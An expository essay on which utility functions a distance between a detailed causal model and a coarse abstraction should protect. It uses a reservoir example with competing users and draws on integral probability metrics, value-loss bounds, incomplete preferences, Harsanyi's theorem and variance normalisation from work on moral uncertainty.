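# Choosing which utility functions a distance between models should protect when the utility is unknown or contested

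## Utilities, coarse models and the distances between their predictions

An integral probability metric measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It uses a class of functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the expected value of any function in the class. Statisticians use these metrics mainly to test whether two samples come from the same source, but they are also useful when somebody has to act on a simplified model. If the functions describe what people might care about, the distance is the largest error the model makes about the average value of the outcome, for anyone whose values lie in the class. Choosing a distance therefore means choosing whose values get this limit on the error. This is hard when nobody is sure what the right values are, or when people who depend on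 the same model want different things.

### Utilities, causal models and the map between them

A *utility function* $u$ gives each outcome a number, and a person with that utility function ranks options by the expected value of $u$, which is its average weighted by probability. Adding 10 to every number or doubling all of them doesn't change this ranking, so it doesn't change the person's choices. But doubling the numbers also doubles any error in the expected value, so comparing one person's error with another's requires a *normalisation*, a rule that fixes the scale of each utility function.

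A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and random background conditions. To *intervene* is to replace some of the equations with fixed values and leave the rest unchanged. Because the background conditions are random, an intervention leads to a probability distribution over outcomes.

The same system can have a detailed causal model and a coarse one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) takes its running example from climate work by Chalupka and colleagues. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across a grid of locations in the equatorial Pacific. The coarse model has one variable that summarises the wind and one that summarises the temperatures, with far fewer possible values. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to what people ordinarily call El Niño.

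An *abstraction* maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one (a whole grid of temperatures to "El Niño", say), and a companion map sends detailed interventions to coarse ones. This gives two ways to predict what an intervention does at the coarse level. One can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the coarse model. The abstraction is exact if both routes always give the same distribution and *approximate* if they sometimes differ. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), which worked out a theory of exact abstraction, notes that in most real settings the mappings between levels are only approximately correct. According to Beckers and colleagues, this was also true of the El Niño model.

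For a fixed intervention, let $P$ be the distribution over coarse outcomes obtained by running the detailed model and translating the result, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the coarse model predicts. The mismatch between them is usually called *abstraction error*, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) uses this term too. $P$ counts as the truth here, and flaws in the detailed model are a separate problem.

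This framework also assumes that utility functions take *coarse* outcomes as their input. If two detailed states map to the same coarse state, no utility function in the framework can rank one above the other, and comparing $P$ with $Q$ will not reveal the information lost in the mapping. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) give an extreme example in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*. One laboratory's lung cancer model abstracts to another laboratory's smoking-and-health model with an error of about 0.385 on their measure. It also abstracts to a trivial model that carries no information, with an error of exactly 0, because the trivial model makes no predictions that could be wrong. A small distance between $P$ and $Q$ is therefore reassuring only to someone who already accepts that the coarse outcomes describe what matters.

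### A reservoir and three people who depend on it

Suppose a water authority runs a dam and has a coarse model with two variables, the gate setting and the water level at the end of the season, which ranges from 0 (empty) to 3 (full). For one gate setting, the true distribution over the four levels is $P = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1)$, while the coarse model predicts $Q = (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2)$.

An irrigator wants as much water as possible, while a builder with a site on the shore wants as little as possible. A fisher benefits only when the water is at level 2. The *error for a utility* is the absolute difference between its expected values under $P$ and $Q$.

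| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Expected under $P$ | Expected under $Q$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Builder | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fisher | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The coarse model gets the average water level exactly right, but it moves probability 0.2 from level 2 to the two neighbouring levels, half to each. These errors cancel for anyone whose utility is linear in the water level, so the model gives the correct expected utility for both the irrigator and the builder, even though they want opposite things. But a fisher who relied on the model would judge this gate setting to be half as good as it is.

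### Distances as the largest error over a class

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2012), in *On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics*, define the distance for a class of functions $F$ as

$$d_F(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F} \left| \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \right|,$$

where the supremum is, for practical purposes, the maximum. Call $F$ the *protected class*. If it contains only the irrigator's and the builder's utilities, the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0, even though the distributions differ. Add the fisher's and it becomes 0.2.

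The bound reaches utilities outside $F$ as well, as long as they differ from a member only in scale and starting point. Say $u = cf + b$, with $f$ in $F$ and $c$ and $b$ constants. Both distributions sum to one, so $b$ adds the same amount to both expected values and drops out of the difference:

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_P[u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \right| = |c| \left| \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \right| \le |c| \, d_F(P,Q).$$

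This one line does most of the work in turning a distance into a guarantee for a particular person. It can also fail to say anything. If no finite $c$ turns a member of the class into $u$, there is no bound on the error for $u$, however small the distance. (A class protects some further functions besides these rescaled members, such as mixtures of them.)

Three classes account for most of the distances in common use.

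- Functions with values between −1 and 1 give *total variation*, which on a finite set of outcomes is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, 0.4 for the reservoir.
- Functions of limited slope, whose values at two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes, give *Wasserstein-1* (also called the Kantorovich metric), which is equally the least amount of probability times distance that one must move to turn $Q$ into $P$, here 0.2.
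- The unit ball of a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a space of functions built from a chosen measure of similarity between outcomes (the kernel), gives *maximum mean discrepancy*, which for a kernel that treats any two different levels as wholly unlike comes to about 0.245.

The fisher's utility changes by 1 between neighbouring levels, so it belongs to the limited-slope class. Its error equals the Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.2, which is the maximum for any utility in the class. The irrigator's and the builder's utilities are also in the class, so they get the same guarantee of 0.2, though their actual error is 0.

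Total variation has two conventions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues define it using functions between −1 and 1, which makes it twice the largest gap in the probability of any event. Many textbooks define it as the gap itself, which is 0.2 for the reservoir. Under the larger convention, the fisher's utility is half of the function $(-1,-1,1,-1)$ plus a constant of one half, so the bound is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and it is tight. Mahajan's lecture notes *Integral Probability Metrics* (2025), which prove the scaling rule in general form, define total variation by the smaller convention but then state the bound for the larger one. Taken literally, that bound would limit the fisher's error to 0.1, when the actual error is 0.2.

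### From a wrong prediction to a worse choice

An error in expected utility does no harm until somebody acts on it. Suppose the authority picks from several gate settings. Each action $a$ has its own true distribution $P_a$ and its own prediction $Q_a$. Write $U(a)$ for the true expected utility of action $a$ and $\hat{U}(a)$ for the coarse model's figure. Let $a^*$ be the action that is really best and $\hat{a}$ the one that looks best on the coarse model. The *value loss* is $U(a^*) - U(\hat{a})$, the expected utility forgone by acting on the coarse model. Adding and subtracting the coarse model's figures splits it into three parts:

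$$U(a^*) - U(\hat{a}) = \big[U(a^*) - \hat{U}(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat{U}(a^*) - \hat{U}(\hat{a})\big] + \big[\hat{U}(\hat{a}) - U(\hat{a})\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat{a}$ has the highest score on the coarse model. Each outer bracket is at most $\varepsilon$, the largest error over all actions. Hence the value loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, and for $u = cf + b$ it is at most $2|c|$ times the largest distance $d_F(P_a, Q_a)$ over all actions. This argument is standard, and *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) uses the same add-and-subtract step to bound the loss from choosing a policy with an approximate model.

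The factor of two arises because the model can underestimate the best action and overestimate a bad one at the same time. The fisher's gate setting has a true value of 0.4 and a predicted value of 0.2. Under a hypothetical second setting, the water ends at level 2 with probability 0.01, but the coarse model predicts 0.21. Both errors are 0.2. An authority using the model to act for the fisher would choose the second setting and lose 0.39, just under the bound of 0.4.

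In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. If the coarse model overstates the value of every action by the same amount, the errors can be large, but the value loss is zero because the ranking of actions doesn't change. The bound requires checking the error for every available action. An error of 0 at one gate setting doesn't guarantee that the irrigator will choose correctly between that setting and another.

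A similar bound holds when decisions come in sequence, but it gets looser as the number of steps grows. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) bounds the loss over $h$ steps by $2h^2|R|$ times the largest error in the abstract model's transition probabilities. Here $|R|$ is the size of the reward, and the error is the sum of absolute differences (total variation without the factor of 1/2). With $h = 1$ this is the bound above for a utility of size at most $|R|$, and with $h = 10$ the multiplier is a hundred times larger.

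Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, study the same question for a controller designed on an approximate model and used in the real system. They credit the probabilist Müller with the general treatment in terms of integral probability metrics. They consider costs that have no upper limit, as in the textbook problem of steering a system whose cost grows with the square of its deviation. Earlier guarantees measured the loss by its largest value over all starting states, which is infinite in such problems, so their bounds are infinite too. Bozkurt and colleagues get useful bounds by measuring the loss relative to a weight that can grow with the state. Unbounded costs are a practical case in which no finite $c$ exists, so a distance based on a class of bounded functions gives no guarantee for them.

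Experiments with *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, show a related loss. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) compares two versions of a problem that differ only in the abstraction. Cumulative regret, the total reward forgone, is much higher when the abstraction fails to preserve the best action. The transfer runs from the detailed problem to the coarse one, so the experiment does not directly test the bound.

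### An error measure that nobody has fixed

The theory of causal abstraction has mostly not settled on a distance, or on a way of choosing one. Beckers and colleagues call the choice "application-dependent" because it depends on what the researcher values. They imagine a dataset with five variables, including gender and height, and a distance that weights each variable by its importance to the researcher. One researcher gives gender zero weight because they don't care about it, while another cares about gender and gives height zero weight. The two can then disagree about whether the same coarse model is a good approximation without either making a mistake. A distance that gives gender zero weight doesn't protect any utility that depends on gender.

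Later work has chosen the distance for other reasons. Zennaro and colleagues list it as one of five free parameters in their definition of abstraction error. They choose the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, because it makes errors behave well when one abstraction follows another, and they note that Wasserstein distances would also work. This is a good algebraic reason, but it is unrelated to who loses what when the prediction is wrong. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras likewise take the discrepancy measure as given in their robust version of the theory.

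The most recent survey of practice, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), notes that there is no consensus on how to measure whether a high-level explanation is valid. They tested more than thirty candidate metrics on ten simulated systems, from a gas to a microprocessor, to find ones that score low on correct abstractions and high on deliberately broken ones. Their own measure passed every test, but it still requires a choice of dissimilarity $D$, for which they mention squared error, maximum mean discrepancy, and the Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergences. Telling valid abstractions from broken ones is a reasonable test, but a metric can pass it without its score indicating anything about a given person's expected utility.

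Some of these candidates have no protected class in the exact sense. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, belongs to a family that Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove overlaps with the integral probability metrics only at total variation. It still protects bounded utilities indirectly, because Pinsker's inequality uses it to bound total variation from above. How a measure combines interventions also matters, because the bound on value loss depends on the worst action. Zennaro and colleagues take the worst case. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues take an average, which is easier to estimate by sampling, but an average error of 0.02 over ten equally weighted gate settings is compatible with an error of 0.2 at one of them.

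Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, come closest to connecting the distance with its use. They want to carry causal conclusions from one population to another, for instance from a city hospital to a rural region. Their definition of error allows any nonnegative discrepancy that is zero only when the two distributions are equal, which already excludes a class containing only the irrigator's and the builder's utilities. A *query* is a number computed from the distribution that follows an intervention, such as expected utility. They prove that the error in a query is at most the bound on the discrepancy times the query's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the query can change per unit of discrepancy. Training on a chosen list of outcomes can sharpen their guarantees, but they warn that it brings no comparable guarantee for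 outcomes left off the list.

In that setting the analyst knows which queries matter. When the utility is known, a distance is hardly needed, because one can compute the error for that utility directly. The need arises when somebody has to build or approve a coarse model before the utility is settled. An authority that consulted the irrigator and the builder, whose interests are opposed, would have found that the model served both perfectly, and still have got the fisher's prospects wrong by half. It could protect every bounded utility instead, but the guarantee would then be looser for people like the irrigator. Which utilities should the distance protect when nobody knows the right one or the people affected cannot agree on one?

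## What a class of utilities says and what it protects

The answer depends on why there is more than one utility to consider. The water authority could list the irrigator, the builder and the fisher for quite different reasons. The formula for the distance would be the same in each case, but the authority would need it to guarantee something different.

### Four reasons to list several utilities

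Sometimes one utility is right, and the authority will find out which before it acts. Suppose an engineer builds the reservoir model in spring, and in summer the government decides whether the dam is for irrigation, building or fishing. The bound on value loss then applies to whichever utility the government picks. Nobody has to compare the irrigator's units with the fisher's to state the bound, because only one of the utilities will count.

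If the answer never arrives, the authority has to choose a gate setting by a rule that works without it. It could maximise the average of the candidate utilities, weighted by how likely each is to be right, or maximise the lowest of their expected values. If the error in each candidate's expected value is at most $\varepsilon$, the error in the weighted average is also at most $\varepsilon$. The same bound holds for the lowest expected value, because the minimum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change among them. The authority therefore does nearly as well, by its own rule, as it would have done with the true model.

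An authority that follows the averaging rule may still do badly by the right utility. If the irrigator's and the builder's utilities are equally likely to be right, their average is 1.5 at every water level, so the rule ranks a full reservoir and an empty one equally. If the authority empties the reservoir and the irrigator's utility is the right one, it loses 3, even with a perfect model.

There may also be no single correct utility. The irrigator, the builder and the fisher will keep wanting different things. Each can still ask for a forecast of how well they would do under each gate setting, correct to within a known margin, which requires a bound on the error for each person's utility. A bound on value loss is less useful to them because it needs a single utility to maximise, and the group's loss can be small even when some members gain a lot at others' expense.

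Suppose the authority maximises the plain average of the three utilities. Setting A leads to level 2 with probability 0.10 and otherwise to level 3. Setting B leads to level 2 with probability 0.11 and otherwise to level 0. The irrigator's and the builder's utilities always add up to 3, so the choice depends only on the fisher's utility, and B is very slightly better. Suppose the coarse model is exactly right about B but gives level 2 a probability of 0.12 under A. The authority then picks A and loses about 0.003 in average utility, but the builder's expected utility is 0.10 instead of the 2.78 it would have been under B. No forecast was wrong by more than 0.02, so the builder could at least have foreseen this outcome.

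Finally, one person can need several utilities. Someone may be unable to say whether a better fishery is worth a lower chance of a full reservoir, yet not be indifferent between them. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed an expected utility theory for them. (Aumann's correction two years later said that one of the theorems was false as stated, though it holds if, for example, finitely many linear functions define the preferences.) Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with whatever rankings the person does have. This function also ranks the pairs the person cannot, so we cannot recover the original preferences from it.

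Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utilities instead, which captures the gaps as well. They start from preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The preferences must be transitive and satisfy two further axioms:

- *Independence*: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, it remains so after one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
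- *Continuity*: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, the first limit is at least as good as the second.

Their theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and, more generally, any compact metric space. Preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if there is a closed, convex set $U$ of continuous utility functions such that

$$p \succeq q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

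If two utilities in $U$ rank a pair of options in opposite orders, the person has no ranking of that pair. The 2002 manuscript of the paper notes that a coalition with one utility per member fits the same description, as does the Pareto criterion, which ranks one option above another only if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. The same mathematics therefore applies to a torn individual and to a group that acts only when it is unanimous.

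Such an agent needs a coarse model to rank actions correctly. Suppose the model's error for each $u$ is at most $\varepsilon_u$. If the coarse model puts action $a$ ahead of action $b$ by more than $2\varepsilon_u$ for every $u$ in $U$, then $a$ really is better. If the agent picks an action that no alternative beats on the coarse model, then no alternative really beats it by more than $2\varepsilon_u$ for every $u$ at once.

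Protecting one summary utility would not be enough for this. Suppose someone cannot weigh fishing against swimming, and swimming is possible at levels 1 and 3 but not at level 0 (no water) or level 2 (weeds). The utilities for fishing and swimming are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. Their sum, $(0,1,1,1)$, is a summary of the kind Aumann had in mind. In the reservoir example, the model underrates fishing by 0.2 and overrates swimming by 0.2, so the error for the sum is 0.

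### How far the protection reaches

A distance protects more utilities than the ones on its list. Write $e(u) = \mathbb{E}_P[u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[u]$ for the error with its sign. Expected values are linear, so for any members $f_1, \dots, f_n$ of the class $F$, any numbers $a_i$ and any constant $b$,

$$\Big| e\Big(\sum_i a_i f_i + b\Big) \Big| = \Big| \sum_i a_i\, e(f_i) \Big| \le \Big(\sum_i |a_i|\Big)\, d_F(P,Q).$$

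If the absolute values of the $a_i$ add up to at most 1, the error for the combination is no larger than the distance. This covers every weighted average of members and the negative of every member.

Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, defines the *maximal generator* of a distance as the set of all functions whose error is at most $d_F(P,Q)$ for every pair of distributions $P$ and $Q$. Müller proves that this set consists of the combinations above whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1, together with their limits. For any utility outside the set, some pair of distributions gives an error larger than the distance. The distance also protects the average utility under a prior over the class. A separate theorem covers continuous priors, under a mild condition that keeps the average finite.

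One of Müller's examples shows that a distance can protect people whose utilities are not in the class. Suppose the class contains only threshold utilities, such as that of a boat owner whose ramp works only if the water reaches level 2. The distance is then the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of $P$ and $Q$, known as the Kolmogorov metric, and for the reservoir it is 0.1. Müller shows that its maximal generator contains exactly the functions whose rises and falls add up to at most 1. The fisher's utility rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the fisher's error is at most $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, which is also the actual error. The irrigator's utility rises by 3, which gives a bound of 0.3.

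In Mahajan's lecture notes, a utility's *gauge* is the smallest multiplier that works for it. The maximal generator gives the smallest gauge, and therefore the tightest bound, of all the classes that produce the same distance. The fisher's gauge is 2 for the threshold class. It is infinite for a class containing only the irrigator's and the builder's utilities, because every combination of those two is a straight line in the water level.

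Dubra and colleagues find that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences if and only if, together with the constants, they generate the same closed convex cone. One can therefore multiply a member by any positive number, add members together or add a constant without changing the preferences. Müller's combinations, by contrast, allow negative multiples, but none larger than 1 in size.

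Preferences alone cannot supply a protected class because of the difference in scale. The full cone contains every positive multiple of each utility, so the largest error over it is either zero or infinite. Because of the difference in sign, a protected class also doesn't show which way anyone's preferences run. The builder's utility is 3 minus the irrigator's, so adding it to a class that contains the irrigator's leaves every distance unchanged. So the distance is the same for a person with only the irrigator's utility, who can rank any two lotteries, and a person with both utilities, who can compare two lotteries only if their average water levels are equal.

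### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

The result on weighted averages matters most when the utilities belong to different people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about group preferences, which Broome (1990) states compactly in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. Suppose that each person's preferences and the social preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that the social preferences are Paretian, meaning that society is indifferent between two options if everybody is, and prefers the first if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the second. Then there are utility functions, one representing each person's preferences, whose sum represents the social preferences.

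The sum in the theorem has no weights because we can choose the scale of each person's utility freely, and choosing the scales amounts to choosing the weights. Once the scales are fixed, the social utility is $\sum_i w_i u_i$ with positive weights, which we can divide by their total so that they add up to 1.

Social utility is a weighted average of individual utilities, and the distance already protects such averages. If each person's utility is in the class, the error in social expected utility is at most $d_F(P,Q)$, and the social value loss is at most twice the largest distance over all actions. The authority can therefore build and approve its coarse model before anyone has settled how much weight to give the fisher's utility relative to the irrigator's.

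Protecting the social utility does not necessarily protect each person's utility. With equal weights, the average of the irrigator's and the builder's utilities is constant, so every coarse model has an error of 0 on it. A model checked only against the agreed social utility could therefore be worthless to both of them.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everybody to agree about probabilities. His proof assumed that the probabilities were objective and known to all. Later proofs allow people to hold different ones, but Broome points out that these proofs rely on the result that if social preferences are coherent and Paretian, everybody must assign the same probability to every event. The reservoir example meets this condition as long as all three people accept the detailed model as the truth. If the fisher expects a wetter season than the irrigator does, the bound on weighted averages still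 holds, but Harsanyi's argument no longer gives a reason to think that social preferences should take that form.

### Caring about whoever is worse off

Many people reject the utilitarian sum because it ignores how well-being is distributed. Suppose the authority instead judges each water level by the utility of whoever does worse, the irrigator or the builder. The irrigator does worse at levels 0 and 1, with utilities 0 and 1, and the builder does worse at levels 2 and 3, with utilities 1 and 0. The authority's utility function is then $(0,1,1,0)$. Its expected value is 0.8 under $P$ and 0.7 under $Q$, an error of 0.1. A distance based only on the irrigator's and the builder's utilities is still 0, so no multiple of it bounds this error.

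The error appears only if the authority first finds out who is worse off at each level and then takes the average. If it compares the two people's *expected* utilities instead, the lower one is 1.5 under both distributions, so using the model causes no error.

An authority of this second kind violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Compare a coin toss between levels 0 and 3 with a coin toss between levels 1 and 2. The irrigator and the builder each expect 1.5 from either toss, so both are indifferent. The authority strictly prefers the second toss because it guarantees that nobody ends up with 0.

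Broome describes an *ex post* approach that makes room for such views by applying the Pareto condition to final outcomes but not to uncertain prospects. Broome also raises a strong, though not necessarily conclusive, objection that almost nothing we call an outcome is final. For example, a swim with friends may lead to cramp, and how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely the cramp is. The objection is especially strong for coarse models, because a coarse outcome groups together many detailed states. If the irrigator does badly in some of the states that make up "level 2" and the builder does badly in others, the minimum of their average utilities at level 2 is higher than the average of the minimum utility in each state. An authority that cares about the worse-off person would then need a finer model as well as a better distance.

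Some classes of utilities are closed under minima, meaning that they contain the minimum of any two of their members. Suppose $u$ and $v$ both have limited slope, so that $u(x) \le u(y) + |x-y|$ for any two levels $x$ and $y$, and likewise for $v$. Then $\min(u(x), v(x)) \le \min(u(y), v(y)) + |x-y|$, so the minimum has limited slope too. The Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.2 therefore bounds the authority's error of 0.1. Taking the maximum of two utilities also preserves limited slope, as does any transformation that never stretches differences, such as one that gives extra weight to the badly off by flattening the gains of the well off. The class of functions with values between −1 and 1 is also closed under minima.

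Maximum mean discrepancy does not always protect the minimum of two people's utilities as strongly as it protects each person's utility. For example, suppose the kernel assigns zero similarity to any two different levels. One person loses about 1.15 at level 0, the other loses the same amount at level 1, and neither loses anything elsewhere. The error in each person's expected utility is at most the distance. But the minimum of their utilities loses 1.15 at both levels, and its error can exceed the distance by about 15%.

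If the people affected might settle on something other than a weighted sum of their utilities, a class that lists only those utilities is too small. The authority can add their minimum to the list or use a class that already contains it.

### What the scale of a utility does

All these bounds assume that somebody has fixed the scale of each utility. By the scaling rule, multiplying a utility in the class by 5 makes its guarantee five times as strict and makes its owner's complaints count five times as much in comparisons between models.

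Scale can also determine which model looks better. Suppose a second coarse model predicts $Q' = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2)$ for the same gate setting. It predicts the fisher's prospects exactly but overstates the average water level by 0.2, so the irrigator and the builder each have an error of 0.2. The fisher has the largest error under $Q$, while the irrigator and the builder tie for the largest under $Q'$. The table divides these errors by three measures of the size of a utility.

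| Divide each utility by its | Largest error with $Q$ (fisher) | Largest error with $Q'$ (irrigator, builder) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 |
| Range | 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 / 3 = 0.07 |
| Standard deviation under $Q$ | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 | 0.2 / 0.92 = 0.22 |

The models tie if the authority normalises by slope, and $Q'$ wins if it normalises by range or variance (or, equivalently, standard deviation). If the authority normalised by slope and then doubled the irrigator's utility because a farm is at stake, $Q$ would win.

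Each of the familiar distances has one of these rules built in. Wasserstein-1 normalises utilities by slope, and total variation normalises them by range. The chi-squared penalty, covered in a later section, comes from the class of all utilities with a standard deviation of at most 1 under $Q$. So anyone who picks a standard distance also picks a way to compare people's stakes, perhaps without noticing.

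Each rule requires something that may not be available. The slope rule requires a meaningful distance between outcomes, which exists for water levels but may not for a list of diseases. The range rule requires a best and a worst outcome. The variance rule requires a *reference distribution*, a trusted distribution for measuring the utility's spread. The choice of distribution affects the result. Computing the fisher's standard deviation from $P$ instead of $Q$ would change the error from 0.50 to 0.41.

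Variance normalisation also magnifies utilities that depend on rare outcomes. Suppose a village downstream cares only about whether the dam fails. If the coarse model gives failure a probability of $p$, the village's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and an error of $\delta$ in the probability becomes $\delta/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the model puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the village's error is 0.0099 when normalised by range, about a twentieth of the fisher's, but 0.99 when normalised by variance, about twice the fisher's. If the model gives failure a probability of 0, the standard deviation is 0 and there is no finite bound.

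The magnification comes from the event's rarity alone, regardless of how bad the event would be. A hundredfold mistake about a dam failure is surely worse than a twofold mistake about fish, but the normalised error would still be 0.99 if the rare event were only a minor inconvenience. The probabilities of rare events are also often the hardest for a model to get right.

### Equal say, and the case for variance

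The main argument for variance comes from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider theories that score each option by the strength of the reasons for it, on a scale that is arbitrary for each theory. They want theories that a person finds equally likely to have equal influence on what the person does, a principle they call *equal say*.

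A seemingly harmless choice of scale can defeat this aim. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If we scale the two to agree about worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions become enormous for the total view and tiny for the average view. The total view then determines almost everything, even for someone who thinks it is unlikely to be correct. The average view determines almost everything if we instead scale them to agree about worlds of $10^{100}$ people.

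An obvious remedy is range normalisation, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, which equalises the gap between each theory's best and worst options. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could equally well use the gap between the worst option and the mean, or between the mean and the best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that those alternatives are worse, because they treat a theory with a few terrible options differently from its mirror image with a few wonderful ones. But they reject range normalisation too. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are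 on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation shrinks the absolutist theory, because a theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal arguments. In the first, a theory that values all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With $n$ options, a theory is a point in $n$-dimensional space and the indifferent theories form a line. The straight-line distance from the point to the line is $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of the theory's values, so equal distance means equal variance. (The paper leaves out the $\sqrt{n}$, which is harmless because it is the same for every theory.) Other distance measures equalize other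 quantities. Adding up the absolute differences equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, and taking the largest difference equalizes the range. They accept that the straight-line distance is not obviously the right one.

Their second argument measures a theory's voting power by how often a small increase in its credence changes the decision. The increase can change the choice between two options only if they were nearly tied, and the chance of this is proportional to the gap in value that the theory assigns them. Equalising the chance of changing a decision therefore equalises the mean absolute difference between options. But changing a decision also brings a larger gain, by the theory's own standards, when the gap is wide. The chance times the gain is proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance.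 The proof assumes a prior that treats all options alike. They tentatively prefer equalising variance because it is the only rule that follows from both arguments.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss an objection to giving theories equal say. Fairness is owed to people, not to theories, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. The three disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they defend equal say only for theories between which there is no fact about relative stakes. In the reservoir example, the objection has force if the three utilities are hypotheses about the one right utility. It has much less if they belong to three people, who can reasonably complain of unfair treatment. Even then, the irrigator may stand to lose a livelihood and the fisher a hobby, and any rule that gives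 their utilities equal spread erases that difference.

Another objection is that the variance depends on how options are counted. MacAskill and colleagues give two theories over four options, with values $(18, 16, 6, 0)$ and $(10, 4, 4, 22)$, both with variance 54. If the last option is split into two versions that differ only trivially, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence relative to the first for no good reason. MacAskill and colleagues reply by giving every option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged.

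Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, makes a related point in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Suppose an agent will learn an irrelevant fact before acting, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, and so could act differently for each colour. If there are two equally likely colours and all these policies count equally, the variance halves for a theory whose stakes all lie in the situation where the ink comes up, and its normalised values grow by a factor of about 1.4. The range does not change, and Armstrong concludes that it has surprisingly good formal properties. Someone who uses variance would have to weight policies so that irrelevant facts make no difference, which requires knowing what is irrelevant to every theory.

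Neither of these problems affects the variance over outcomes in the table above. If level 2 is split into two sublevels that the fisher likes equally, its probability is split between them and the standard deviation is still 0.4. But the equal-say arguments don't support using that figure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the variance over *options*, because say is influence over choices, and a single gate setting involves no choice. The variance over outcomes, pooled across all the gate settings, equals the variance of expected utility between settings plus the average variance within them. For somebody whose fortunes depend mostly on the rain, nearly all of the pooled variance may lie within settings, where the authority has no influence. Dividing by the standard deviation over outcomes would then give this person much less say than the arguments justify.

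Using options instead can go wrong in practice if the scale is calculated from the model's predictions. In the two gate settings from the previous section, the fisher's true values are 0.40 and 0.01, and the coarse model predicts 0.20 and 0.21. The true standard deviation between the settings is 0.195, so the fisher's error of 0.2 comes to about 1 after normalisation. The standard deviation of the coarse model's predictions is only 0.005, so the same error comes to 40. The coarse model wrongly predicts that the choice barely matters to the fisher, which makes the scale calculated from its predictions far too small.

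A *narrow* normalisation rule rescales the theories afresh for each decision, while a *broad* rule rescales them once, over all the decisions the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad rules, partly because narrow ones can lead to cycles. They construct a case, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories, in which a narrow rule picks B over A, C over B and A over C. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow rules, because hardly anybody could say where an option stands among all possible options. For a coarse model that people will use for many decisions, a broad rule seems better. The engineer has to fix the distance before knowing which gate settings will be available, and a narrow rule would change the meaning of "a good enough model" with every decision.

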